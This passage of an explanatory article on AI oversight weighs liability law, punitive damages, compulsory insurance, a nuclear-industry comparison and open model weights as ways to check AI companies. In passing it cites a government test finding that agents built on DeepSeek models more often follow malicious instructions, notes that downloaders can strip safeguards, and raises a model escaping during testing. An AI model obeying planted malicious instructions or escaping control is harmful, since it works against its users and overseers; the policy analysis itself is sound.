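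Liability works much less well for a catastrophe, because the damage can exceed what the company is worth, and if everyone died, no one would be left to sue. Suppose a month's delay would cost Anthropic $3 billion and remove a 0.1% chance of a disaster that does $10 trillion of damage. The delay prevents an expected loss of $10 billion, so it is worthwhile for society. But Anthropic's owners can lose only the $1.5 trillion that the company is worth, so their expected loss is $1.5 billion. That is less than the cost of the delay, so they would do better to release the model at once.

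Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, proposed in 2024 that courts award punitive damages after smaller accidents that could have been far worse. Suppose there are 100 such accidents for every $10 trillion disaster, and the company could pay only $1.5 trillion of the disaster's cost. To make up for the other $8.5 trillion, courts would have to award $85 billion in punitive damages for each accident. The US Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should rarely exceed nine times the actual harm, so an accident that did $10 million of damage would seldom lead to more than $90 million. Legislators would probably have to change the law for the proposal to work.

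Compulsory insurance would give insurers a financial reason to check AI companies' safety. An insurer that charged careless companies more would have to find out which ones were careless. But an insurer that covers only the first $10 billion of damage loses the same amount whether a disaster costs $10 billion or $10 trillion, so it has no financial reason to give the worst cases special attention. Many insurers would also rather not cover AI. Brundage and colleagues want governments to decide quickly on insurers' requests to exclude AI risks, and to require the AI companies they buy from to carry insurance that explicitly covers those risks.

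America's nuclear industry shows how insurance can make companies police each other. Each operator must buy $500 million of cover, and if an accident costs more, all the operators share the next several billion dollars. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the operators set up an institute that inspects every plant, and a bad rating can raise a plant's insurance premium. The operators have a reason to be strict because they would all pay for one another's mistakes, whereas AI companies would not under the White House accord. But the nuclear institute keeps its ratings secret, and the law caps the nuclear industry's total liability far below the cost of the worst possible accident.

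Liability rules can also weaken an assessment. In Connecticut's trial scheme, a company that passes can use the result to support its defence in a civil case, so a lenient certificate would be worth money. An early version of the FRONTIER Act, published in June, would have protected IVOs from lawsuits except over wilful misconduct. Few people might take on the work without some protection, but this much would have left a careless assessor with little to fear.

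### Open models

Mistral argues that companies can do without many of these arrangements by publishing their models' weights. Anyone can then download a model, test it and publish the results without the company's permission. The company can't choose its critics, pay them or edit what they write.

Outsiders can test some aspects of a model's safety after its release without special access from the developer. In September 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation published an evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that had given it no such access. It found that AI agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions. The center belongs to the Commerce Department, which has an interest in making Chinese products look bad, but other researchers can download the same models and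 check the results.

Publishing the weights doesn't reveal how a company trained a model, what its own tests found or how it uses unreleased versions. The company also can't take the weights back if an outsider discovers something terrible, and people who download them can remove the safeguards. Mistral's answer is that its customers add their own controls. That is reasonable when the customer is a bank, but a criminal has no reason to add them. An open release would also come too late to help if a model escaped during testing.
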